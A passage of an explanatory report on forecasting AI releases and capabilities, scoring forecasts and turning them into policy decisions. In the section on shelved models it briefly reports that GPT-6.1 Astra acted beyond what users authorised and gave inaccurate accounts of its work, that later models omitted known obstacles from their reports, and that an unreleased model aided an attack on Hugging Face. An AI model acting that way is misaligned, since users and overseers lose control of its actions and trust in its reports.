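Screenshots from different users are stronger evidence than repeated articles because they make a forgery less likely. Suppose a genuine model name appears in 60% of the periods before a release and 10% of other periods, a ratio of 6. Suppose also that when no genuine name appears, someone posts a fake 20% of the time. An unchecked screenshot then has a ratio of 0.68/0.28, or about 2.4, and raises a 20% chance of release to 38%. If enough users find the name in their own accounts to rule out a fake, the ratio rises to 6 and the chance to 60%. More screenshots can't raise it above that, because genuine names sometimes appear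 when no release follows.

Some supposed leaks are fake. Kiến Thức describes files on Hugging Face that someone had presented as a partly trained version of the next Mythos. People could recreate the numbers in the files from the file names, so the files probably contained random data.

Other traces were harder to interpret. In October, the open-source tool LiteLLM automatically added an entry for "claude-fable-5-5", apparently from Microsoft's cloud catalogue. The entry disappeared when nobody could confirm it. On 1 November, a user posted a hidden "Mythos 5.5" label from the code of Anthropic's website, and the label was gone the next day. Even a genuine label may be a placeholder. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra later in November, it compared the model with Claude Fable 5.2, not 5.5.

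The Codex name turned out to be right. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two to three weeks after the first reports.

### When a model exists but doesn't come out

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, in October, but never did. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* describes a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September that the company had scrapped the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model was less "lazy" than the model before it but didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised, or report accurately on its own work. The many outlets that repeated the Journal's story added no evidence, but the original report was far stronger evidence than a screenshot because an official spoke on the record.

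The probability of a release is the product of the probabilities of several steps. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a finished model exists, an 80% chance that the developer then plans to release it this quarter, and a 75% chance that it passes its tests in time. The chance of a release is then 54%. Proof that the finished model exists would raise that only to 60%. News about the tests would change the estimate much more, but outsiders rarely get it.

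The release of one model did not guarantee the release of its sibling either. OpenAI upgraded Sol to version 6.1 at its developer conference, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. The day before, news had come out that Astra's version would not appear.

#### From GPT-6.1 to GPT-6.2

Outsiders learned about some of the events between the two models weeks late:

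| Date | Event | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run for future versions of Astra | 1 September |
| 20 September | A research model gets onto the internet, and OpenAI stops training its most capable models | 25 September |
| By 28 September | OpenAI scraps the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training | 23 October |
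| By 31 October | Some Codex users get GPT-6.2 Astra | About 2 November |
| Second half of November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | The same day |

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the research model in the September incident wasn't GPT-6.1 Astra, so the pause in training isn't necessarily connected to the cancelled release. Dates need checking as well. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but this doesn't fit the 11-day pause described in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Counting back 11 days from 1 October gives 20 September, the date in Mint.

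At the end of September, the public evidence about when the next Astra would be released was mixed. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI intended to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. OpenAI could therefore try to fix the faults with more reinforcement learning instead of starting again, which suggested a delay of weeks or months. But as far as outsiders knew, OpenAI had paused that kind of training. It resumed within days of the cancellation, but outsiders did not know this for the next three weeks and so had reason to be too pessimistic.

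TecnoAndroid's *GPT 6.1 Astra verso il debutto, spunta anche GPT 6.2 Betelgeuse* predicted that GPT-6.1 Astra might arrive the following week, because OpenAI had let users save a usage-limit reset for later. The article mentions a DeepSeek version numbered 1017, so it probably dates from the second half of October, well after OpenAI had cancelled the model. Companies change usage limits for many reasons, such as keeping subscribers, so the likelihood ratio for such a change is probably close to 1.

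Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra launched nearly two months after the cancellation. The new model still had a problem of this kind. According to the system card quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI may have judged this fault less serious than those of GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders could not have known in advance which faults it would consider serious enough to stop a release.

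Other models disappear without getting a public name. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased model had played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI had since deactivated it. Forecasters can allow for this by asking about a product line instead of a version number. For example, "Will OpenAI release a successor to GPT-6 Astra by 30 November?" would have resolved as "yes", while the same question about "GPT-6.1 Astra" would have resolved as "no".

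## Settling on a probability and scoring past forecasts

A forecaster who correctly predicts a release can still be wrong about a public score. The new model also has to score high enough, and someone has to publish the result before the deadline.

### One probability from three estimates

Suppose a question asks whether a model that the public can use will have a published score of at least 60% on a certain benchmark by 30 June. Suppose also that only one developer is close. The forecaster can split the question into three steps:

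| Step | Probability | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A model with the ability exists by the deadline | 0.85 | Trend |
| The developer releases it in time, if it exists | 0.75 | Pre-release signals |
| Someone reports a qualifying score in time, if the model is out | 0.90 | Judgement about past reporting |

The chance of a "yes" is 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.57, or 57%.

The first step can be illustrated with the benchmark from the earlier worked forecast, which has a difficulty of 158 and a slope of 0.15. A score of 60% requires a capability of about 161. If the trend puts the best model at 165 by the deadline, and such forecasts have a standard error of about 4 points, there is roughly an 85% chance that the model will be capable enough to score 60%.

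For the release, suppose the developer's past schedule suggests a 60% chance, or odds of 1.5. A new model name then appears in its software, and such names are twice as common before a release as at other times. This doubles the odds to 3, a probability of 75%. The 0.90 is mostly judgement. Developers nearly always publish some scores with a new model, but they may leave out this benchmark, and an independent tester may need another month.

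Forecasters can easily count the same delay twice. Most public trends use release dates, so they already include the usual wait between training and release. The 0.85 therefore has to come from a trend that uses the dates models finished training. The 0.75 also has to allow for a model that finishes training just before the deadline.

Small errors compound when the forecaster multiplies the three estimates. If all three are off by 5 points in the same direction, the right answer is 48% if they are too high or 68% if they are too low. The calculation also ignores other developers. A second company with an independent 30% chance of producing a qualifying score would raise the total from 57% to 70%. The real increase would probably be smaller, because the same obstacle could delay both companies.

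### What one outcome says about a forecaster

The most common way to score a probability is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The 57% forecast scores (0.57 − 1)² ≈ 0.18 after a "yes" and 0.57² ≈ 0.32 after a "no". Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

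Suppose a rival had said 90%. The rival scores 0.01 after a "yes" and 0.81 after a "no". If the true chance is 57%, the rival will score better 57% of the time despite being badly overconfident. Over many similar questions, the rival would average 0.35, and a forecaster who said 57% would average 0.25. That gap would reach twice its standard error after about 36 independent questions.

On questions whose true chance is near 50%, a careful forecaster's average Brier score is barely better than that of someone who always says 50%. Brier scores are therefore mainly useful for comparing people who answered the same questions.

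Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025) gives a confidence level for each prediction and explains that predictions made with 90% confidence should be right nine times out of ten, a property forecasters call calibration. But questions about AI are rarely independent. Timothy B. Lee gave a 75% chance that big technology companies would spend over $500 billion on capital projects, and an 80% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic would both reach their revenue goals. A collapse in demand for AI could have made both predictions wrong, so together they are less informative about his calibration than two unrelated predictions would be.

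### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest, which publishes a monthly newsletter about AI, asked 421 people to forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. It found them mainly through the newsletter and posts on X. Most had some experience in AI but no more than five years of it, and half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value:

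| Question | Value when the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| RE-Bench (an expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
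| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the root-mean-square error was about 12 points. That is close to the error of the simplest date-based method in the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues, even though most of their test periods were shorter than a year.

Some of the accuracy was luck. OpenAI announced o3's FrontierMath score of about 25% while the survey was open. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards, so the near-perfect overall median combines two opposite errors. The test conditions also changed, since the 25% came from OpenAI's own test, while Epoch AI, whose results settled the question, never measured o3 above 18.7%.

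The RE-Bench outcome is also uncertain, because it comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, so the 86% in the last column may refer to the old figure.

#### Why the benchmark forecasts missed

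Epoch AI read the explanations that a few dozen respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts and found two likely causes of the 20-point miss. Some respondents ignored the trend and argued that the tasks were hard. Others thought developers would avoid publishing high hacking scores because they might attract scrutiny. The 82% outcome suggests that the 66% forecast by Pimpale and colleagues for January 2026 was also too low by a similar amount.

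Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. They argued that reasoning models suit coding tasks, that developers optimise for this test in particular, and that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores start climbing. Epoch AI accepts all three arguments and isn't sure why the forecasts were too high. It doubted that faulty tasks had capped scores near 80%, partly because models had collectively solved 87% of the tasks. But it wrote this before OpenAI published its audit. Models that had seen the solutions in training could have passed some faulty tasks, so the 87% doesn't rule out a lower ceiling for models that hadn't.

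Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark scores slightly less accurately than those who expected them later, but the difference could easily be chance. A person's timeline for human-level machines is apparently a poor guide to how well they forecast next year's scores.

#### Dangerous abilities and revenue

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median forecast for an increase was 60% for the hacking rating, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, which gives Brier scores of 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. The average is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters.

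OpenAI's definition of the High level explains much of the error in the weapons forecast. A model could reach that level either by enabling experts to develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many respondents doubted the first, and Epoch AI thinks they were right, but they underestimated how much models could help people without expertise.

The question was about OpenAI's rating, not real-world harm. In the eight-week laboratory trial, models from mid-2025 gave novices no clear advantage on the core tasks. A respondent could have rightly doubted how much AI helps in a laboratory and still have lost points when OpenAI raised the rating.

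The revenue forecasts had the largest error. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December the total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting point, but it grew by a factor of about 4.8. Some respondents may have confused annualised revenue with the year's total, but of the 33 who explained their forecasts, nine mentioned annualised revenue and only two clearly meant the full year.

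The AI Digest has since opened a survey for 2026. Once its questions resolve, the results will show whether benchmark forecasts were as accurate for 2026 as they were for 2025.

### Panels that expected slower progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and members of the public has mostly set its benchmark forecasts too low.

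In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. According to a comment under the report, this was only 5 of 15 problems. With so few problems, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. But the panel was forecasting the best reported score, so it should have allowed for lucky results.

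The panel's forecast of METR's 80% time horizon looked too low even sooner. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists predicted the longest horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

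Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling time of about seven months, close to METR's original long-run trend. At the more recent doubling time of 4.2 months, the forecast would have been about six hours. Most panellists either didn't know about the faster trend or expected it to end.

The experts' forecast may look more accurate than it was. If METR lacks the long tasks it needs to publish a higher figure for 2026, the recorded error will be only 18 minutes because the measurements stopped.

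The same panel gave a median date of 2030 for an 80% horizon of eight hours. Eight hours is fewer than one and a half doublings from Mythos Preview's result, or nine to ten months even at the slower pace, so the median implies a sharp slowdown. Panellists also gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, if it arrives before 2100. They were asked when most panellists will agree that it exists, so their answers are partly forecasts of the panel's own opinions. Such questions are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first panel report after an error over a question with this kind of framing, according to the page for its *Introducing LEAP*.

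#### Were these separate mistakes?

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts from several groups with actual results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated the results most, AI experts underestimated them less, and company leaders slightly overestimated them. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

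Todd, a member of the panel, made the same kind of mistake in 2025 by predicting that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026, though part of the later rise came from Epoch AI's correction of the benchmark. Todd attributes the low forecast partly to choosing a rate between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster trend after it, when the faster trend in fact continued. Todd also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as tiny, although on an S-curve it is nearly as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

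The blog Astral Codex Ten describes two views among forecasting researchers that bear on whether forecasters should now raise all their estimates. One is that all these misses may come from a single mistake. AI abilities rise together, so anyone who underestimated the general pace from 2022 to 2026 would have been wrong on dozens of questions at once, and progress may return to a slower pace later. The other view is that the usual method, starting from historical rates and adjusting slightly, works badly for AI, and that broad theories such as scaling laws work better.

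The results don't settle this, but the time-horizon forecast shows that "historical rate" can mean very different things. A forecaster who used the rate since 2024 would have done much better than one who used the rate since 2019. The AI Digest respondents' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, which is also a good reason not to raise every forecast by a fixed amount. In the 57% example, evidence of past underestimation would mainly justify raising the 0.85, because it has little bearing on whether a developer will cancel a release.

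### How the AI Futures Project graded its scenario

*AI 2027* made many specific predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own predictions for 2025 by estimating how fast each measure was moving compared with the scenario. A pace of 0.5 means progress was half as fast as predicted. For example, the scenario had the leading company's value reach $500 billion about two months after publication. OpenAI took about six months, a pace of roughly a third.

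In February, they put the overall pace at about 65%, and by July a preliminary update had raised it to about 75%. The result depends on how they average. Counting each prediction separately, instead of grouping similar ones first, gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84% for the February data. The grade for a single measure can also depend on which trajectory it is compared with. METR's 80% time horizon was moving at 1.04 times the pace of the trajectory the project intended, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in its published graph, which contained an error.

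The measures also differ in importance. Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflects benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while AI's contribution to speeding up research was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. The main claim of *AI 2027* is that AI research will enter a rapid feedback loop, and a high average could hide the failure of that claim. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction.

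#### From 2031 back to 2027

The project's forecast dates have moved both later and earlier. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) reports that the project's December 2025 model put automated coding in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, about four years later than its old model. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was faster growth in METR's time horizons. Another was that Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for automated coding from three years to one.

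That change alone removes about 1.6 doublings from the forecast, or more than six months at Kokotajlo's assumed doubling time of four months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which horizon would be long enough, or whether any would be. They added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, and their dates moved only slightly.

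The largest revision came on 10 November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, meaning AI so capable that a company would prefer it alone to the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's previous median was about 2030.

The forecasters inferred from METR's report that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November. They then reran their model, kept only the simulated futures with that speed-up, and got a median date of February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May made the date later. Their simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

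A result the old model gave a 4% chance is a good reason to doubt that model, but the number of methods makes the new dates look more certain than they are. Several of the methods depend on the same report or on Anthropic's own data, so they could all be wrong together. METR also would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of that on a logarithmic scale, its contribution falls from 1.7 times to about 1.2. Using only the futures that match 1.7 excludes this possibility.

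The project also judged in February that AI's help with research was far behind its scenario, and in November that it was five months ahead. Some of that change is probably real, but it suggests that nobody can yet measure this help well. thezvi thinks some people are overreacting and puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but also argues that many people should have moved their dates months earlier. Both criticisms can be right, because people who ignore gradual evidence tend to make one large change later.

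### Can AI systems make these forecasts?

AI forecasters are language models in a harness that searches for information and produces probabilities. In some, models from several companies research different parts of a question and debate the answer. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes how developers replay old questions, using only the information available at the time, to see which instructions would have worked best. Such a backtest can be unreliable if the outcome is in the model's training data.

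The forecasting site Metaculus (2026) reported in February that people still forecast better than AI. It projected that AI would overtake its user community by April and its paid professionals by mid-2027. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* shows AI still approaching the community's level in May, so the April projection was a little early.

AI forecasters improved quickly after that. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its continually updated test. On 5 September, an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournament results to exhibition matches rather than strict tests.

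Metaculus also compares a team of the ten best AI forecasters with a team of ten professionals. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the AI team's scores, where zero is a tie:

| Season | AI team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
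| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the latest one about 94% of the time. This doesn't prove they are equally good, because a modest difference could go undetected. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI. The quality of a team's forecasters also matters more than their number, since a team of all 274 AI forecasters scored −12.1.

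These tests provide less evidence about forecasts several years ahead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term. The limitation is real, though Good Judgment has an interest in pointing it out because it sells human forecasts.

#### Forecasting scientific advances

AI systems did much worse at predicting scientific results. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026 into about 17,400 questions. They tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each on events that happened after its training data ended.

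The models were good at choosing how an advance would happen. GPT-5.4 picked the right approach from four options 79% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. But no model was right more than 53% of the time about whether an advance would happen at all, and always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. The models were also overconfident. Searching the web for earlier research helped but didn't solve the problem.

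When the researchers asked for dates, every model's predictions were too late on average, by 9.5 months for GPT-5.4. It predicted November 2029 for one finding about opioid drugs that appeared in December 2025. Part of this bias may come from how the researchers chose the events. Every advance in the set had happened by March 2026, so the test left out advances that took longer than expected. Even a well-calibrated forecaster's dates would be too late on average for such a set. The near-chance results on whether an advance would happen are harder to attribute to the choice of events, though specialised forecasting systems might do better than these six models.

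#### Forecasting AI with AI

AI forecasters have also underestimated AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. These problems are a small set of famous mathematical problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September, though mathematicians may need several years to confirm it. If the solution holds, a 5% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90.

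Astral Codex Ten asked researchers at the institute whether it would help to have an AI forecaster adopt the views of people who expect fast progress. They said the system then raises all its estimates without working out what those views imply. When the institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they were also significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how a new law would change a risk.

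These systems can still do much of the preparatory work. One read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for a single question, so they should easily be able to search developers' pages for signals or count past release delays. A forecaster could use such a system to help estimate the 0.75 and the 0.90 in the earlier example, and check any estimate of the 0.85 against a fitted trend. Anyone who relies on one should score its forecasts about AI separately, because a good average across questions about elections and papal travel could hide a consistent error about AI.

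## Turning a forecast into a policy decision

Suppose a health minister hears of a 10% chance that AI will be able to break into ordinary hospital networks next year. To decide whether to act, the minister also needs to know what protection would cost, how much damage it would prevent, how long it would take to install, and whether the government could undo it after a false alarm.

### When acting pays

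Suppose that protecting the hospitals costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the capability arrives. A ministry that acts pays C whatever happens. A ministry that does nothing loses L with probability p, which comes to pL on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when C is less than pL, or

p > C / L

This is the cost-loss rule. Say the protection costs £100 million and would prevent £2 billion of damage. In units of £100 million, the cost is 1 and the avoidable loss is 20:

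| | Capability arrives | Capability doesn't arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry acts | 1 | 1 |
| Ministry does nothing | 20 | 0 |

The ministry should act if the probability is above 1/20, or 5%. At 10%, doing nothing costs 2 on average, twice as much as acting. L includes only preventable damage, so if an attack would do £3 billion of damage and the protection would stop two-thirds of it, L is still 20.

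The rule also shows how precise a forecast has to be. Even a ten-point error in the earlier forecast of 57% would leave the probability far above 5%, so the ministry would still act. The difference between 3% and 8% would change the decision, and forecasts of such unlikely events are hard to get right. The AI Futures Project gave less than a 4% chance to a research speed-up that it inferred only three months later. A government with a 5% threshold would not have prepared for it.

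A low threshold also produces many false alarms. If the ministry acts on 20 unrelated warnings, each with a 5% chance of being right, it should expect 19 to be wrong. It breaks even on average, spending 20 to avoid a loss of 20, but hospital managers may stop listening long before the real threat arrives. The ministry should raise C to account for that loss of trust.

### Lead time and response time

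Protection helps only if it is ready before the capability arrives, so the p in the rule should be the chance that the capability arrives *after* the protection is in place but within the ministry's planning period.

Suppose the chance of arrival is 10% within one year, 30% within two and 50% within three. If installation takes two years and half-finished protection is useless, starting now helps only if the capability arrives in the third year, so p is 20% instead of 50%. Starting now is still worth the cost. A ministry that treated the median date, three years away, as its deadline might wait a year before starting, and would then have a 50% chance of finishing too late.

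Recent laws show how slowly governments respond. California's legislators introduced SB 53, a law on frontier AI, on 7 January 2025. The governor signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, just under a year after its introduction, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). He had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. Illinois passed its own law on 29 May 2026, but the independent audits it requires don't start until 2028, 19 months later. If the hacking time horizon that AISI measures keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will grow about sixteenfold in that time.

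OpenAI publicly warned about Astra 27 days before its release. A hospital mainly worried about criminals using downloadable models has more time to prepare, because open-weight models have recently trailed frontier models in hacking by four to seven months. Even added together, these two periods are shorter than the time California took to pass a law and bring it into force.

### Where the rule breaks down

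#### People disagree about the loss

An official who puts the avoidable loss at 20 would act if the probability were above 5%. A colleague who puts it at 4 would act above 25%, and one who puts it at 200, fearing attacks on every hospital at once, would act above 0.5%. If all three accept a 10% forecast, the first and third would act and the second would not. A better forecast would settle their disagreement only if it moved the probability above 25% or below 0.5%.

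#### Some measures prevent only part of the loss

If a measure costs the same but prevents only half the damage, the threshold doubles to 10%. A cheaper measure can also be worth taking when full protection isn't. For example, if training hospital staff costs 0.1 and prevents a loss of 4, its threshold is 2.5%. At a probability of 5.5%, both measures pass the test, but training is the better choice because it saves 0.12 on average after its cost, while full protection saves 0.10. The cost-loss rule compares one measure with doing nothing, so the ministry still has to compare the measures with one another.

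#### Waiting can be worth more than acting

Suppose again that the chance of arrival is 10%, and that better tests in three months will show for certain whether the capability is coming. If the ministry waits, there is a 2% chance that the capability will arrive too soon for a later start to help, and an 8% chance that the ministry will still be able to protect the hospitals in time. Waiting then costs

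0.02 × 20 + 0.08 × 1 = 0.48

on average, less than half the cost of acting now. If the chance of being too late is 5% instead of 2%, waiting costs 1.05 and the ministry should act at once. The probability of arrival is 10% in both cases, so the simple rule would recommend acting in both.

#### Some steps can be undone

A ministry that hires extra security staff on short contracts can end the contracts if the threat fades. If it can recover half of its spending after a false alarm, the threshold falls from 5% to about 2.6%. This favours starting with steps that are easy to reverse. Officials should also weigh the difficulty of repealing a law against its benefits.

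### Acting early or waiting for evidence

Bengio and colleagues describe the choice between acting early and waiting as an "evidence dilemma". It arises because AI capabilities improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess.

The case for waiting is that early evidence can be badly misleading. For example, AISI found that AI helps non-experts write plans for recreating a virus. A government that had based strict rules on that finding would have overestimated how much mid-2025 models helped novices in the laboratory trial.

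Early rules can also become outdated. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and therefore needs extra safeguards, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice expected these duties to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say the threshold may have been right when the Act passed, but cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed it within a few years.

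The case for acting early is that some harms can't be reversed, and conclusive evidence may come only after they have happened. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, advise governments to use simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as well as observed harms. They also argue that early design choices shape a technology for decades, as happened with the internet. But that argument also supports waiting, because a mistake in an early law can last just as long.

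Waiting also affects the kind of law that governments eventually pass. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, expects that after a severe AI incident, legislators who know less about the subject will act under intense public pressure. Wiblin wants governments to slow AI development, which is a reason to favour early drafting. Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, are much less sure about slowing down, but in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* they warn that a backlash could produce poorly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. People who disagree about slowing AI can therefore still agree that governments should prepare their options now.

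### Commitments with a trigger

Governments can avoid part of the dilemma by deciding now what will happen if a model reaches a stated capability threshold. Someone who expects the capability in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2040 can agree on the same plan, because most of its burdens apply only if a model reaches the threshold.

These plans are often called if-then commitments. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, mostly voluntarily. The EU's code of practice makes them more specific. A developer that signs it must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. It may proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must also act if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, so a forecast can trigger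 safeguards before a test does.

The hardest part is deciding where to put the threshold. It has to be low enough to leave time for the response:

trigger level = dangerous level / 2^(response time / doubling time)

Suppose a government considers an 80% hacking horizon of eight hours dangerous and needs 12 months to respond. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, the government should act when it reaches about 1.4 hours. Under AISI's older estimate of 8 months, the government would have waited until 2.8 hours. If the faster pace is correct, waiting until then leaves only seven months, so the response comes five months late.

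A threshold also works only if someone can tell when a model has reached it. OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a firm answer on Astra, and METR thought Anthropic's models might have crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic believed they hadn't. Starting the response as soon as a developer can't rule out the capability would save time but cause more false alarms.

Developers can also change their own thresholds. California's SB 53 allows this as long as a large developer publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. A government that wants a firmer commitment has to write the threshold into law, which makes it harder to correct if it is wrong.

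### What developers have to tell governments

A few laws and codes now give governments information that outside forecasters rarely see:

| Rule | What the developer provides | Who receives it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Estimates of when it will reach its next risk tier, and plans for the next six months | The European Commission's AI Office | Published 10 July 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
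| New York's RAISE Act | Summaries of the same kind | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | An annual independent audit | The public, in summary | From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, if later |

#### Europe asks for a forecast

Of these four rules, only the EU code requires developers to estimate, for each risk with defined tiers, when they will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of their existing models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

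CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with binding duties under the AI Act. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The forecasts may reach the AI Office late. A developer has to finalise its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, and then has five business days to give the AI Office access. A company signing up with its first model could therefore meet both deadlines and leave officials only about a week to read its forecast. The report on the model itself is due by launch day, but the AI Office can allow another 15 business days if the developer sends an interim version. The forecasts are more useful for later models, because the developer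 has to review its framework at least once a year.

Developers' forecasts may also be biased toward late dates, which attract less scrutiny and make action seem less urgent. The code lets developers draw on estimates they have made with other companies, so several similar dates may rest on the same evidence. The provision on timelines doesn't require developers to compare old estimates with what happened. The AI Office could keep the estimates and make the comparison itself, using Brier scores when developers give probabilities.

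#### American states ask about current risk

SB 53 applies this duty to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires them to send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

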